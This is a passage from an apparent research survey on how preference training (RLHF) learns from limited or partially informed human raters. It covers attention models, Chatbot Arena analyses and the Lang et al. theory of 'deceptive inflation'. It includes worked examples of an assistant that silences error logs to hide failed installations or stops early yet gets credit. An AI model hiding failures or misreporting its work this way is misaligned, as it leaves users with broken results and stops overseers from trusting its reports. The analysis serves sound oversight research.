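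If two answers are close in quality, it hardly matters which one the policy learns to give, but if one has a serious flaw that the human can't see, the learner treats that flaw as trivial. Safety problems may often be hidden in this way, because an answer with an obvious flaw loses the comparison.

Labels alone can't separate true difference, attention and default. Take the earlier raters who pick a cautious correct answer over a confident wrong one 38% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.5. Many combinations produce it:

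| Default η | Attention β | True advantage of the cautious answer Δ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | Any value |

For any rewards and any levels of attention, the model reproduces the labels exactly if each pair's default is set to its observed log-odds minus β · Δ. The labels alone therefore can't determine the rewards or the levels of attention. This is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with planners and reward functions, here in a model whose parts have a natural interpretation.

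If we assume there are no defaults, the majority in each comparison favors the better answer, because attention can't be negative. But the learner still can't tell how much better it is, since any rewards that agree with the majorities will fit if β equals the log-odds divided by Δ. The learner therefore has no basis for choices like the earlier one between a safe answer and a gamble.

Xing gives a local version of the argument using Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter changes. For one pair, the Fisher information matrix for η, β and Δ has rank one, so the learner can estimate only a single combination of the three from the labels, η + β · Δ. Repeating the comparison makes this estimate more precise but doesn't help the learner separate the three parameters.

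### Information falls with the square of attention

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label gives the learner the most information about the size of the gap between two options when raters split close to 50–50. But raters who aren't paying attention also split 50–50, and their labels contain no information about the goal, even though each label has the maximum possible entropy of 1 bit.

For low attention, Xing derives the approximation

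I(Δ; label) ≈ ½ · σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) · β² · Var(Δ),

in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. If attention falls by a factor of 10, the information in each label falls by a factor of about 100. The factor σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) shows that a strong default does further damage. If raters with no attention to value would pick the confident answer 95% of the time, this factor is 0.05 instead of its maximum of 0.25.

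Xing also works out how many labels it takes to decide which of two answers is better. Suppose the learner knows that there is no default, knows β, and knows that the true difference is either δ or −δ. To be wrong with probability at most α in either case, it needs at least

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ · tanh(βδ/2))

labels. The proof compares the distributions of n labels in the two cases. A learner that is right at least 95% of the time in both needs the total variation distance between these distributions to be at least 0.9. The KL divergence between them is n · βδ · tanh(βδ/2), and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how large the total variation distance can be for a given KL divergence.

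For a true gap of 1 and an error of 5%, the formula gives these figures. The last column shows how many labels a simple majority vote would take:

| Attention | Raters picking the better answer | Information per label | Lower bound on labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | about 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0018 bits | about 324 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.000018 bits | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |

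At attention zero no number of labels is enough, because the rater is target-blind for the two cases and the two-world bound applies.

At attention 0.01, settling a single distinction would take about 32,400 labels, roughly as many as InstructGPT had comparison prompts. Developers don't ask raters to compare one pair of answers that many times, so a reward model would have to identify many pairs that differ in the same way and pool their labels.

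These figures also assume that the learner knows the default exactly. When attention is low, a systematic error in the default that is far too small to notice in an audit can outweigh all the information the labels carry about true value. With attention 0.01 and a true gap of 1, the better answer has a log-odds advantage of only 0.01. If the worse answer sounds very slightly more confident, giving a default of −0.02, raters pick the better answer 49.75% of the time, and 100,000 labels would provide fairly strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

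### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Low attention on every pair would mostly slow learning down. Attention that varies between pairs can also make the fitted reward wrong. Xing's example has three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0. There is no default, so most raters pick the better answer in every pair. With the numbers scaled so that the smallest log-odds is 0.4, the comparisons look like this:

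| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Raters picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |

Perhaps C has an obvious fault that B avoids, while A is a subtle answer whose merits are hard to see beside either of the others. If raters compare the three pairs equally often and C's score is fixed at 0, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 0.98 and B about 1.11. The fit ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and raters prefer it to each of the others more often than not. It predicts that raters will pick B over A 53% of the time, when they actually pick A 60% of the time.

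No set of scores could have matched all three percentages. The first two rows imply that A should score 0.4 above both B and C, so B and C should score the same, but B beats C by 2.0. Scores can fit a set of comparisons exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop, and the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. The fit instead gives each answer roughly its average margin of victory. B therefore scores higher than A, because B beats C easily and both of A's wins are narrow.

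The result also depends on which pairs raters compare. If nobody compares B with C, the fit puts A on top, even though the missing labels were all informative and mostly correct. In the linear approximation that Xing uses for small log-odds, A comes out on top whenever raters compare B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, for log-odds of any size, a Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence of raters' actual choice rates from the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When no scores fit those rates exactly, changing the mix of comparisons therefore changes what the reward model learns, even with unlimited labels and the same rater behaviour.

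The loops in this example are milder than the circular preferences that Nash learning can handle. Without defaults, the majority in every comparison prefers the option with the higher true value, so uneven attention alone can't make preferences circular. It does make the strengths of the preferences inconsistent, which is enough to cause errors in a model that infers value from strength.

A developer could check for uneven attention by testing whether the log-odds add up to zero around loops of comparisons. Passing is weak evidence that the scores are right. Suppose raters give a fixed bonus to any answer in a familiar format and pay equal attention to every comparison. The bonuses cancel around any loop, so Bradley-Terry scores fit perfectly, but each score mixes true value with format. The overrated confident answers in the earlier example would pass for the same reason.

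### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing removed ties and any pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

The test splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets of the same size. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the real votes, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulated votes. Noise alone would produce a share this high less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

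This is reasonably good evidence that single scores don't fully describe the votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after allowing for sampling noise. The result also depends somewhat on how the analysis treats ties. It weakens to p = 0.06 if each tie counts as half a win for both models, and disappears if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes.

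Limited attention is only one possible cause of these cycles. Each vote comes from a different visitor with a different prompt, and combining votes from people who want different things can create cycles by itself. Xing says the results are consistent with limited attention but don't establish it as the mechanism. The breakdown by subject doesn't identify the cause either. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but with so few votes this could be chance (p = 0.088). Mathematical prompts showed no excess, although checking a mathematical answer can take as much care as checking code.

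A larger analysis points partly the other way. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used about 1.8 million Arena votes to study comparisons between near-copies, such as two versions or two sizes of the same model. These votes were less even than Bradley-Terry scores predict, whereas they should be more even if near-copies are hard to tell apart and therefore get less effective attention. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of one model, 1.26 times between sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times between other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

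One explanation comes from an old idea in the theory of choice. When two options share most of their features, people compare them on the few that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than when the options are unlike and the choice depends more on taste. Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, which fits this account. They can't rule out another explanation, that voters differ in taste and related models share the features on which tastes differ.

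These results count against the natural guess that near-copies get the least attention. They don't refute the attention-scaled channel, which allows any level of attention for any pair and so could assign more to near-copies. That flexibility is a weakness, because the theory makes few predictions until somebody specifies what attention depends on. Bakshi and colleagues avoid the problem by tying decisiveness to facts they fixed before looking at any votes, such as which lab made each model.

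Ties might also explain part of the pattern. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. If people who notice no difference call a tie instead of guessing, dropping the ties removes the low-attention votes and makes the remaining ones look decisive. Counting ties as half-wins reduces the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so ties probably don't explain the whole pattern.

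It is unclear how far these findings apply to preference training. Arena scores rate models across all prompts, while a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt. Training data also often pair two answers from the same model, which are the closest near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues found that human raters in one dataset of summary comparisons were 1.17 times as decisive as predicted on such pairs, but the training portion of the data by itself didn't show the effect.

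The quality of a Bradley-Terry fit is easy to overestimate because the fit usually produces a ranking even when the votes follow no common order. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, point out that it always does so when a chain of comparisons connects all the items. They test whether votes line up with a ranking more than random votes would. On Arena votes, their test and a Bradley-Terry analysis agreed about a group of LLaMA models but gave contrasting evidence about a group of Pythia models, a difference that a developer couldn't see from the finished scores alone.

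### Response times as extra evidence

If labels can't distinguish a pair of nearly equal options from a pair whose difference the rater can't see, a developer could record something else about the rater. Xing examines data from an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known for all 31,854 judgements.

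A single label carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference (its direction and size), but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The true difference affected the log-odds six times as strongly for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. By the square law, the least sensitive person would need to judge a very close pair about 36 times to give as much information as the most sensitive person gives in one judgement.

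The experimenters also recorded where people looked. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as the increase from one full step in the true difference. This resembles a default, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that response times can greatly reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs. It uses a drift diffusion model, in which people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so clear choices are quick. When rewards are linear in known features, the error from labels alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Labels reveal little about the size of a large reward gap between two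 options because they are almost always the same. At a gap of 5, raters following the Bradley-Terry model choose the higher-reward option more than 99% of the time, and a label provides less than 3% as much Fisher information about the gap as it would at a gap of 0.

Response times may be less useful for language models. *ResponseRank* (2025) analysed text-preference data, using agreement between raters to measure the strength of a preference. The typical correlation between a rater's response time and preference strength was only −0.08. Reading speed and skimming probably account for much of the variation in response times.

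Response time helps measure how large a difference appears to the rater, but it can't measure a difference that never affected the rater's thinking. In the bar experiment, everything relevant was on the screen, so a slow response usually meant a close pair. A rater who doesn't know that a citation is invented sees two good answers, and may take as long as for any other close pair or may answer quickly because nothing seems to need checking.

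### When the floor depends on the number of labels

Cao's error floor comes from Fano's inequality, a basic result in information theory. Suppose one of M equally likely goals is right, and a learner guesses which after seeing data that carry I bits of information about it. The learner's remaining uncertainty is log₂ M − I bits. Someone who knew the right goal could remove it by telling the learner whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and naming the goal if it was wrong, which takes at most log₂ M more. So

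log₂ M − I ≤ 1 + P(error) · log₂ M,

and rearranging gives

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

Cao applies this to the chain from values to judgement to label, where I is at most C, the smaller of the two steps' capacities. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. This bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that for values of a given complexity, "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound".

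The conclusion depends on the assumption that each example has its own target. The learner acts on a target using only the surrounding context and the feedback about that target. More examples can teach it how to interpret feedback, but they concern other targets, so they contain no information about the current one.

Suppose a shop stocks 1,024 products. Each customer wants one of them, chosen at random, and answers a single yes/no question before the assistant picks a product for them. The answer carries at most 1 bit, so the assistant's error rate is at least 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, however many customers it has already served. The actual error rate is 99.8%, because even a perfect answer to the best question leaves 512 products.

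If every customer wants the same product, the assistant has up to n bits after n questions, and the bound becomes 1 − (n + 1)/10. It falls to 0.7 after two labels and to zero after nine, when it becomes uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. Nine perfect answers still leave two products to choose between, and a tenth identifies the right one. With labels that carry 0.28 bits each, like those of the 80% rater, the bound is uninformative after 33 labels.

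Ordinary preference training is much closer to the case of a single fixed goal. Developers fit one reward model to all the labels because they expect a judgement about one summary to help predict judgements about others. The InstructGPT reward models predicted new raters' choices about 70% of the time, which would be very unlikely if each comparison had its own unrelated target. So Cao's theorem sets no floor for a developer who can keep collecting informative labels about the same goal.

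Fresh targets better describe a deployed model that serves many users with different wishes, each of whom gives it one piece of feedback. Even then, the theorem makes the strong assumption that the context contains no clue to which target is right. Someone who writes "explain this to my six-year-old" has already ruled out most of the answers that other users might want.

Cao also suggests that limited capacity may help to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. On this account, once the useful information runs out, further training fits the remaining regularities in the feedback. This could happen, but with a fixed goal and informative labels, the useful information doesn't run out after any set amount of data. A default that leads raters to favour agreeable answers is a simpler explanation that doesn't require limited capacity.

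Fano's inequality still gives a useful result for a fixed goal when attention (β) is low. Xing shows that the result depends on the total information from successive labels, and that each label's contribution grows with β². Suppose there are 1,024 possible goals, and that under every goal the true difference in each comparison lies between −1 and 1. Identifying the right goal with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 13 labels at attention 1, about 1,180 at attention 0.1 and about 118,000 at attention 0.01. These limits apply even if the learner chooses each comparison based on the labels so far. Careful selection can help by finding comparisons that raters judge with more attention, but it can't get more information from a comparison than the rater's attention allows.

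### How fast error falls under a correct rater model

The learner can do much better if its model of the raters is right. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study rewards that are linear in d known features of an answer, with raters who follow a known rule such as the Bradley-Terry model. The average squared error in the estimated reward gaps falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The typical error falls as n^(−1/2), so four times as many comparisons halve it. No method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case.

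People may care about only a few of the features. Yao and colleagues show that if only k of the d features affect the reward, the best possible squared error is proportional to k · log(d/k)/n, even when the learner doesn't know which k matter. With 4,096 features of which 20 matter, the numerator falls from 4,096 to about 106, so a given accuracy would take very roughly a fortieth as many labels. The method that achieves this exact rate must search every possible set of k features, which is impractical, but a standard method that penalises large weights comes close under some further conditions.

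Yao and colleagues' lower bound also grows with the square of rater noise. Noise in their model is the inverse of attention, so learning from raters with a tenth of the attention takes about 100 times as many labels, as in Xing's calculation. Unlike Xing, they assume that every comparison has the same known level of noise, so low attention raises the cost of labeling without distorting the result.

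The error in this theorem is an average over the pairs that raters compared, so it gives little information about other pairs. If raters compare medical answers only with each other and legal answers only with each other, the labels may not determine how the reward for medical accuracy compares with the reward for legal accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues similarly find that the number of labels a learner needs depends on how strongly raters favour one answer in each pair and how well the comparisons connect the answers to one another.

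Li, Yi and colleagues prove the same rate for the trained policy in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (January 2026). When a policy is trained on n prompts with a KL penalty, its shortfall on new prompts, compared with the best possible policy, falls as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The rate doesn't depend directly on the number of features. The main condition is that the training prompts cover the relevant features, so that any part of an answer's features that training never explored shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. With 10,000 prompts, the n^(−1/2) guarantee also requires about 10⁸ steps of ordinary gradient ascent, or about 10¹⁶ if each step uses only one random prompt.

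This result shows that a policy can generalise well from a limited set of prompts when the reward is correct. It does not address learning from human feedback. Here n counts prompts rather than labels, and training uses the true reward for every answer, so there are no raters who could make errors. If training uses approval instead, and approval is also linear in the features, the same proof shows that the policy approaches the one that maximises approval. Li and colleagues warn that stable training would pass on biases in the data.

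If raters' attention is uneven, a learner can converge at this rate on the wrong goal. Suppose good formatting is worth 1, and raters judge pairs that differ only in formatting with attention 1. A real citation is worth 5 more than an invented one, but raters judge pairs that differ only in this way with attention 0.1. They pick the better-formatted answer 73% of the time and the real citation 62% of the time, so the majority prefers the better answer in both cases. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry learner will assign 1 to formatting and 0.5 to a real citation, which fits the labels perfectly. It will then score a well-formatted answer with an invented citation 0.5 above a plain answer with a real one, although the plain answer is better by 4.

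## Raters who see or understand only part of what the model did

An attentive rater can still misjudge an output when important evidence is out of view. A coding assistant may run fifty commands and give its user a three-line summary, and a research assistant may read web pages that the rater never opens. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what preference training learns in such cases. Earlier theory, including the proof by Skalse and colleagues that Bradley-Terry labels determine every return up to a constant, assumed that raters see everything.

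### Rating by belief

In the model, the policy sees the full state of the world at every step. Each course of events s produces an observation o, such as a log file, and the rater sees only o. The rater then forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind the observation, and scores the observation by its average true value under that belief:

approval of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

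where G(s) is the true value of s and the sum runs over all courses of events. When comparing two observations, the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with these averages as the hidden scores.

This rater knows the goal perfectly, has no bias towards confident or well-formatted answers, and lacks only knowledge of what happened. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic picture of real raters and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

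Standard training treats each label as a judgement of what actually happened, even when the rater saw only part of it. If a given state always produces the same observation and the learner has unlimited labels, the reward model scores each course of events by how much the rater approves of what they observe, up to a constant. The policy then learns to maximise average approval instead of average true value. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

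### A hidden error message

Suppose an assistant installs a program and the log shows only errors. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −5. The assistant can add a few characters to its command that discard any error messages. A rater who sees no error message and believes with probability p that all went well scores the silent log at

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−5) = 6p − 5.

A visible failure scores −5, so a rater prefers the silent log whenever p is above 0. Even a rater who is 99% sure that the assistant hid a failure slightly prefers it. This preference is reasonable, because a probable failure is better than a certain one, but it rewards the assistant for discarding the message.

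Hiding a failure usually makes it worse, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If a hidden failure is worth −6, silence scores 7p − 6 and beats a visible failure whenever p is above about 14%. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, and a rater who sees a silent log is 90% confident that it worked. The silent log then scores 0.3. The assistant's two ways of installing the program compare as follows:

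| Assistant's method | Average true value | Average approval | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.40 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Discards errors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Overestimation is the amount by which approval exceeds true value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Each is otherwise zero. A success is worth 1 but appears to be worth 0.3, so the rater underestimates it by 0.7. A hidden failure is worth −6 but also appears to be worth 0.3, so the rater overestimates it by 6.3. Discarding errors lowers true value by 0.10 but raises approval by 0.53, so standard training leads the model to discard them.

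### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For every policy, the averages satisfy

approval − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues use overestimation and underestimation to define two ways a policy can fail relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and average approval are higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and average true value are lower. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, which would have taken 15 minutes to explain, and leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the student makes less progress.

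The paper's theorem compares a policy that maximises approval with one that maximises true value. It has three conditions:

- each state always produces the same observation
- the first policy doesn't also maximise true value
- the second policy doesn't also maximise approval.

The policy that training selects must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy. Replacing the best policy with the selected one raises approval and lowers true value, so the left side of the equation rises. The right side can rise only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. In the installation example, the left side rises by 0.63, all of it from overestimation.

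*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result for AI agents: an inferior policy can look optimal only if evaluation errors favour it by enough to offset its loss in true return. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and a developer can't use it to predict how large that loss will be or whether real training will find such a policy. The definition of deception doesn't require intent, so a policy that discards errors because this raised its reward counts as deceptive.

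Overestimation by raters isn't a reliable sign of a bad policy, so an audit that finds it doesn't by itself show that training went wrong. Lang and colleagues construct small cases in which raters overestimate the trained policy even though it is the best one available, and others in which they underestimate a trained policy that is far from the best.

### When good work leaves no trace

In another of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. A quiet installation prints nothing if it succeeds and an error if it fails. The assistant can instead print a full log, which proves that the installation worked but clutters the screen. If stopping after Python is worth 0, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a full log 4 and a failure −1. The installation works half the time.

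If the log contains nothing about NumPy, either the quiet installation worked or the assistant never tried. The average scores depend on how likely the rater thinks the first explanation is:

| What the assistant does | True value | Approval if the rater thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Approval if the rater thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
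| Installs with a full log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Training selects the full log when the rater is suspicious, which is overjustification, and selects stopping when the rater is trusting, so the assistant gets credit for work it never did. The quiet installation is actually the best choice, but training doesn't select it at any level of trust, because stopping always produces the silent log, while a quiet installation produces it half the time and a visible failure otherwise. Finding raters with more accurate beliefs wouldn't solve this.

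The trusting case also counts as overjustification under the formal definition, because stopping avoids the small underestimation (0.25) that the quiet installation would have caused. But an assistant that stops and prints nothing hasn't justified anything, so the definition is broader than its name suggests.

Labelling by a different rule might not help. Lang and colleagues give a case with three actions, in which two outcomes look identical to the rater and the best action occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. Standard training has to give the identical-looking outcomes the same reward. If that reward is higher than the third outcome's, the policy picks the action that most reliably leads to the identical-looking outcomes. If it is lower, the policy picks the action that always leads to the third outcome. Neither is the best action, so standard training can't produce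 a policy that picks the best action, whatever labels the rater gives.

### A rater who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues prove that average approval equals average true value for every policy if the rater knows exactly what the policy does in every situation, knows how the world responds, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. Such a rater could calculate the policy's expected value without looking at the log.

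In the first example, a rater who knows that the assistant shows its errors can treat silence as proof of success. The rater then gives silence a score of 1, so average approval is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−5) = 0.40, which is the true value. If the rater knows that the assistant discards errors, silence means a 90% chance of success, and the rater gives it a score of 0.30, which is also the true value.

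The rater in the earlier table held the second belief throughout. That belief was accurate for the assistant that discarded errors, and the rater's average score for that assistant was exactly right. But the rater judged the other assistant by the same belief, so training still selected the wrong assistant. To avoid this, raters would have to revise their beliefs whenever the policy changed, but standard training changes the policy after the raters have finished. Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, which seems fair for any large model, since even its developers can't predict exactly what it will do.

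### What labels reveal when the learner knows the rater's belief

The second half of the paper is about how much a better model of the rater could achieve. If the learner knows what the rater saw and exactly what the rater believed on seeing it, then with unlimited labels it can learn how much the rater approves of each observation, up to a constant. It must then infer true value from approval.

Two value functions lead to the same labels if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. Lang and colleagues also assume that the value of a course of events is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, which rules out some of these alternatives. Write B for the matrix that turns true values into the rater's averages, and Γ for the matrix that adds up state rewards. What remains uncertain is the set

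ker B ∩ im Γ,

which contains the value functions that are sums of state rewards and that average to zero under every belief. The paper calls this set the ambiguity. The labels determine true value up to a constant exactly when the set contains nothing but zero.

In the NumPy example, it does contain only zero. If we set the value of stopping at 0, a rater who gives a quiet success a 10% chance scores silence at 0.5. A learner given this 10% figure can solve 0.1 × (value of a quiet success) = 0.5 and get the correct value, 5. It can then identify the quiet installation as best, even though no label favoured it. The learner also needs the value of stopping after Python, an outcome the rater can never identify with certainty. It can calculate this value from logs that the rater reads correctly, because those logs contain the same steps in other combinations.

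In the paper's other example, the possible loss has no limit. The assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, after installing the drivers it needs. A successful installation prints the same message whether or not the command was set to discard errors. Suppose the rater, on seeing that message, thinks both versions of the command equally likely. If someone added 100 to the value of succeeding with errors discarded and subtracted 100 from the value of succeeding with errors shown, the averages behind the rater's labels would stay the same, and so would the labels. A learner that settled on this altered value function would always discard errors. However much damage a hidden failure did, a large enough adjustment of this kind would outweigh it.

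The rater would give the same labels under either of these two goals, so even a perfect model of the rater can't separate them. Modelling the rater's beliefs correctly can even lead to a worse result than ignoring them. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which standard training finds the best action, but some of the value functions that fit the labels under the correct model favour a worse one. The learner would need some further reason to choose among these functions, or a cautious way of acting when it can't choose.

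### Tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated rater and trained on the rater's exact choice probabilities. They compared standard training with a version that had the rater's belief built in. A hidden CUDA failure lowered the reward by 1 more than a visible one did.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief on seeing a silent log | Standard training | Training with the belief built in | Truly best |
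|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Discards errors | Discards errors | Install, showing errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs, showing errors | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a full log | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

Standard training never found the best policy, while the other version found it three times out of four. The other version failed in the first row because of the ambiguity between the two kinds of successful CUDA installation. The same ambiguity was present in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore supports only the two NumPy results.

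The second row is also a case of overjustification. With a 10% chance of success, trying to install CUDA has an expected total reward of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping after the drivers. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failed attempt scores stopping at −4.4. The policy therefore attempts the installation in full view, because this looks better to the rater than appearing to have hidden a failure.

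The team also varied the rater's belief and the penalties for hiding errors and printing full logs. The point at which standard training switched between behaviours matched the theory exactly for CUDA, and in all but four settings for NumPy. These tests confirm the calculations but don't measure how often the problem occurs with real raters, whose beliefs are less simple.

Nobody can know a real rater's beliefs exactly, so the paper includes a robustness theorem. If there is no ambiguity and the learner's model of those beliefs is slightly wrong, the resulting error in true value is at most proportional to the error in the model. The constant of proportionality can be large, depending on how well the rater's beliefs separate different courses of events.

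In the NumPy example, suppose the rater gives a quiet success a 10% chance but the learner estimates that figure at 11%. The learner then values a quiet success at about 4.5 instead of 5 and still chooses correctly. If it estimates 20%, it values a quiet success at 2.5. That makes the quiet installation worth 0.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for the full log, and the overjustification returns. The theorem covers only sufficiently small errors, and ten percentage points is not a large error in estimating someone else's beliefs.

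### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

A person reading a log of several thousand lines forms impressions of a few things that matter to them, such as whether the program works and whether it is safe to run, rather than assigning probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced the log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) rebuilds the theory on this basis, treating true value as a weighted sum of features and the rater's belief as an estimate of how much of each feature is present.

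This version also covers raters who see everything but don't understand it. In one of the paper's examples, the rater reads a program and misses its security flaw. Suppose a working program is worth 3 and a flaw reduces its value by 4. The rater scores the flawed program at 3, the same as a safe one. If raters never notice a flaw in any of the programs they compare, the learner can't infer the penalty for flaws from their labels. If the comparisons also include a program with an obvious flaw, which the rater scores at −1, the learner can infer the penalty and apply it to the program with the hidden flaw, lowering that program's value from 3 to −1.

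A single well-chosen example can therefore remove an ambiguity that any number of the original comparisons would have left. In general, the ambiguity vanishes when raters' beliefs vary across the examples in enough independent ways to cover every feature that the policy's behaviour can have. But the learner must be able to detect the hidden flaw itself, and it also needs information that the rater missed it. Without that information, it would infer from the rater's score of 3 that this flaw was harmless.

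The learner doesn't need to know exactly which features the rater has in mind. The paper proves that, under similar conditions, the learner only needs a richer set of features that can express both what happened and what the rater believed happened. It suggests taking these features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. One set of representations would describe what the policy did, and another, adapted to imitate the rater, would describe what the rater thought it did. The developer would fit the reward to the second set and then apply it to the first.

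If the only problem is that the rater can't see part of the record, training is almost the same as ordinary preference training, except that the reward model reads only what the rater saw when it learns from the labels, and reads the full record when it scores the policy. A reward model that reads full records from the start is trained on raters' approval of runs in which the assistant discarded an error, so it learns that discarded errors are acceptable. A model trained only on the visible logs learns that errors are bad, and may then give a lower score to a full record that contains one.

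This change would be easy to make but is untested. The reward model would have to score full records accurately after training only on partial ones. It would also have to make the same assumptions as raters about the missing parts. If it treated a missing outcome in a log as a possible hidden failure, while raters assumed that all was well, it would interpret their approval as evidence that they didn't mind hidden failures.

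### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters who see everything that happened can still disagree about what it shows, because they have different expectations of what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. A rater who watches a clip of perfect driving along the cliff may prefer it for its speed. If the trained car can't drive that precisely, learning from this preference will lead it to take the cliff road and fall off.

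Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but changes what the rater scores. The rater judges how good each action is for the driver they imagine, compared with that driver's usual choice in the same situation, rather than adding up the rewards in the clip. The best belief for the rater to hold is the one whose labels let training produce the best policy it can from the given comparisons. If the system has real limitations, the best belief may be that it will sometimes make mistakes.

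Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of a wrong belief. If a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the loss is at most 10. That figure allows for a policy that spends all its time in the misjudged situation. If it spends only 5% of its time there, in the discounted sense, the limit is 0.5.

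The theorem assumes single-step comparisons, noiseless labels, a policy that can choose separately in every situation, and training that follows every label. The proof also needs the ideal belief to be right about how much better one action is than another, although noiseless labels depend only on which action is better. Language models most clearly violate the assumption of separate choices, since changing a model's behaviour on one prompt changes its behaviour on many others.

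One test of the idea used a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. Each agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the simulated rater could be wrong about that rate. Three of the four agents earned their highest average return when the rater's belief was accurate. The agent that never moved at random averaged 7.92 with an accurate rater and 3.47 with one that assumed half its moves were random. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which averaged 3.11 when the rater assumed it made none and 1.47 when the rater was right. For the agents that moved at random more often than that, an accurate belief helped only slightly.

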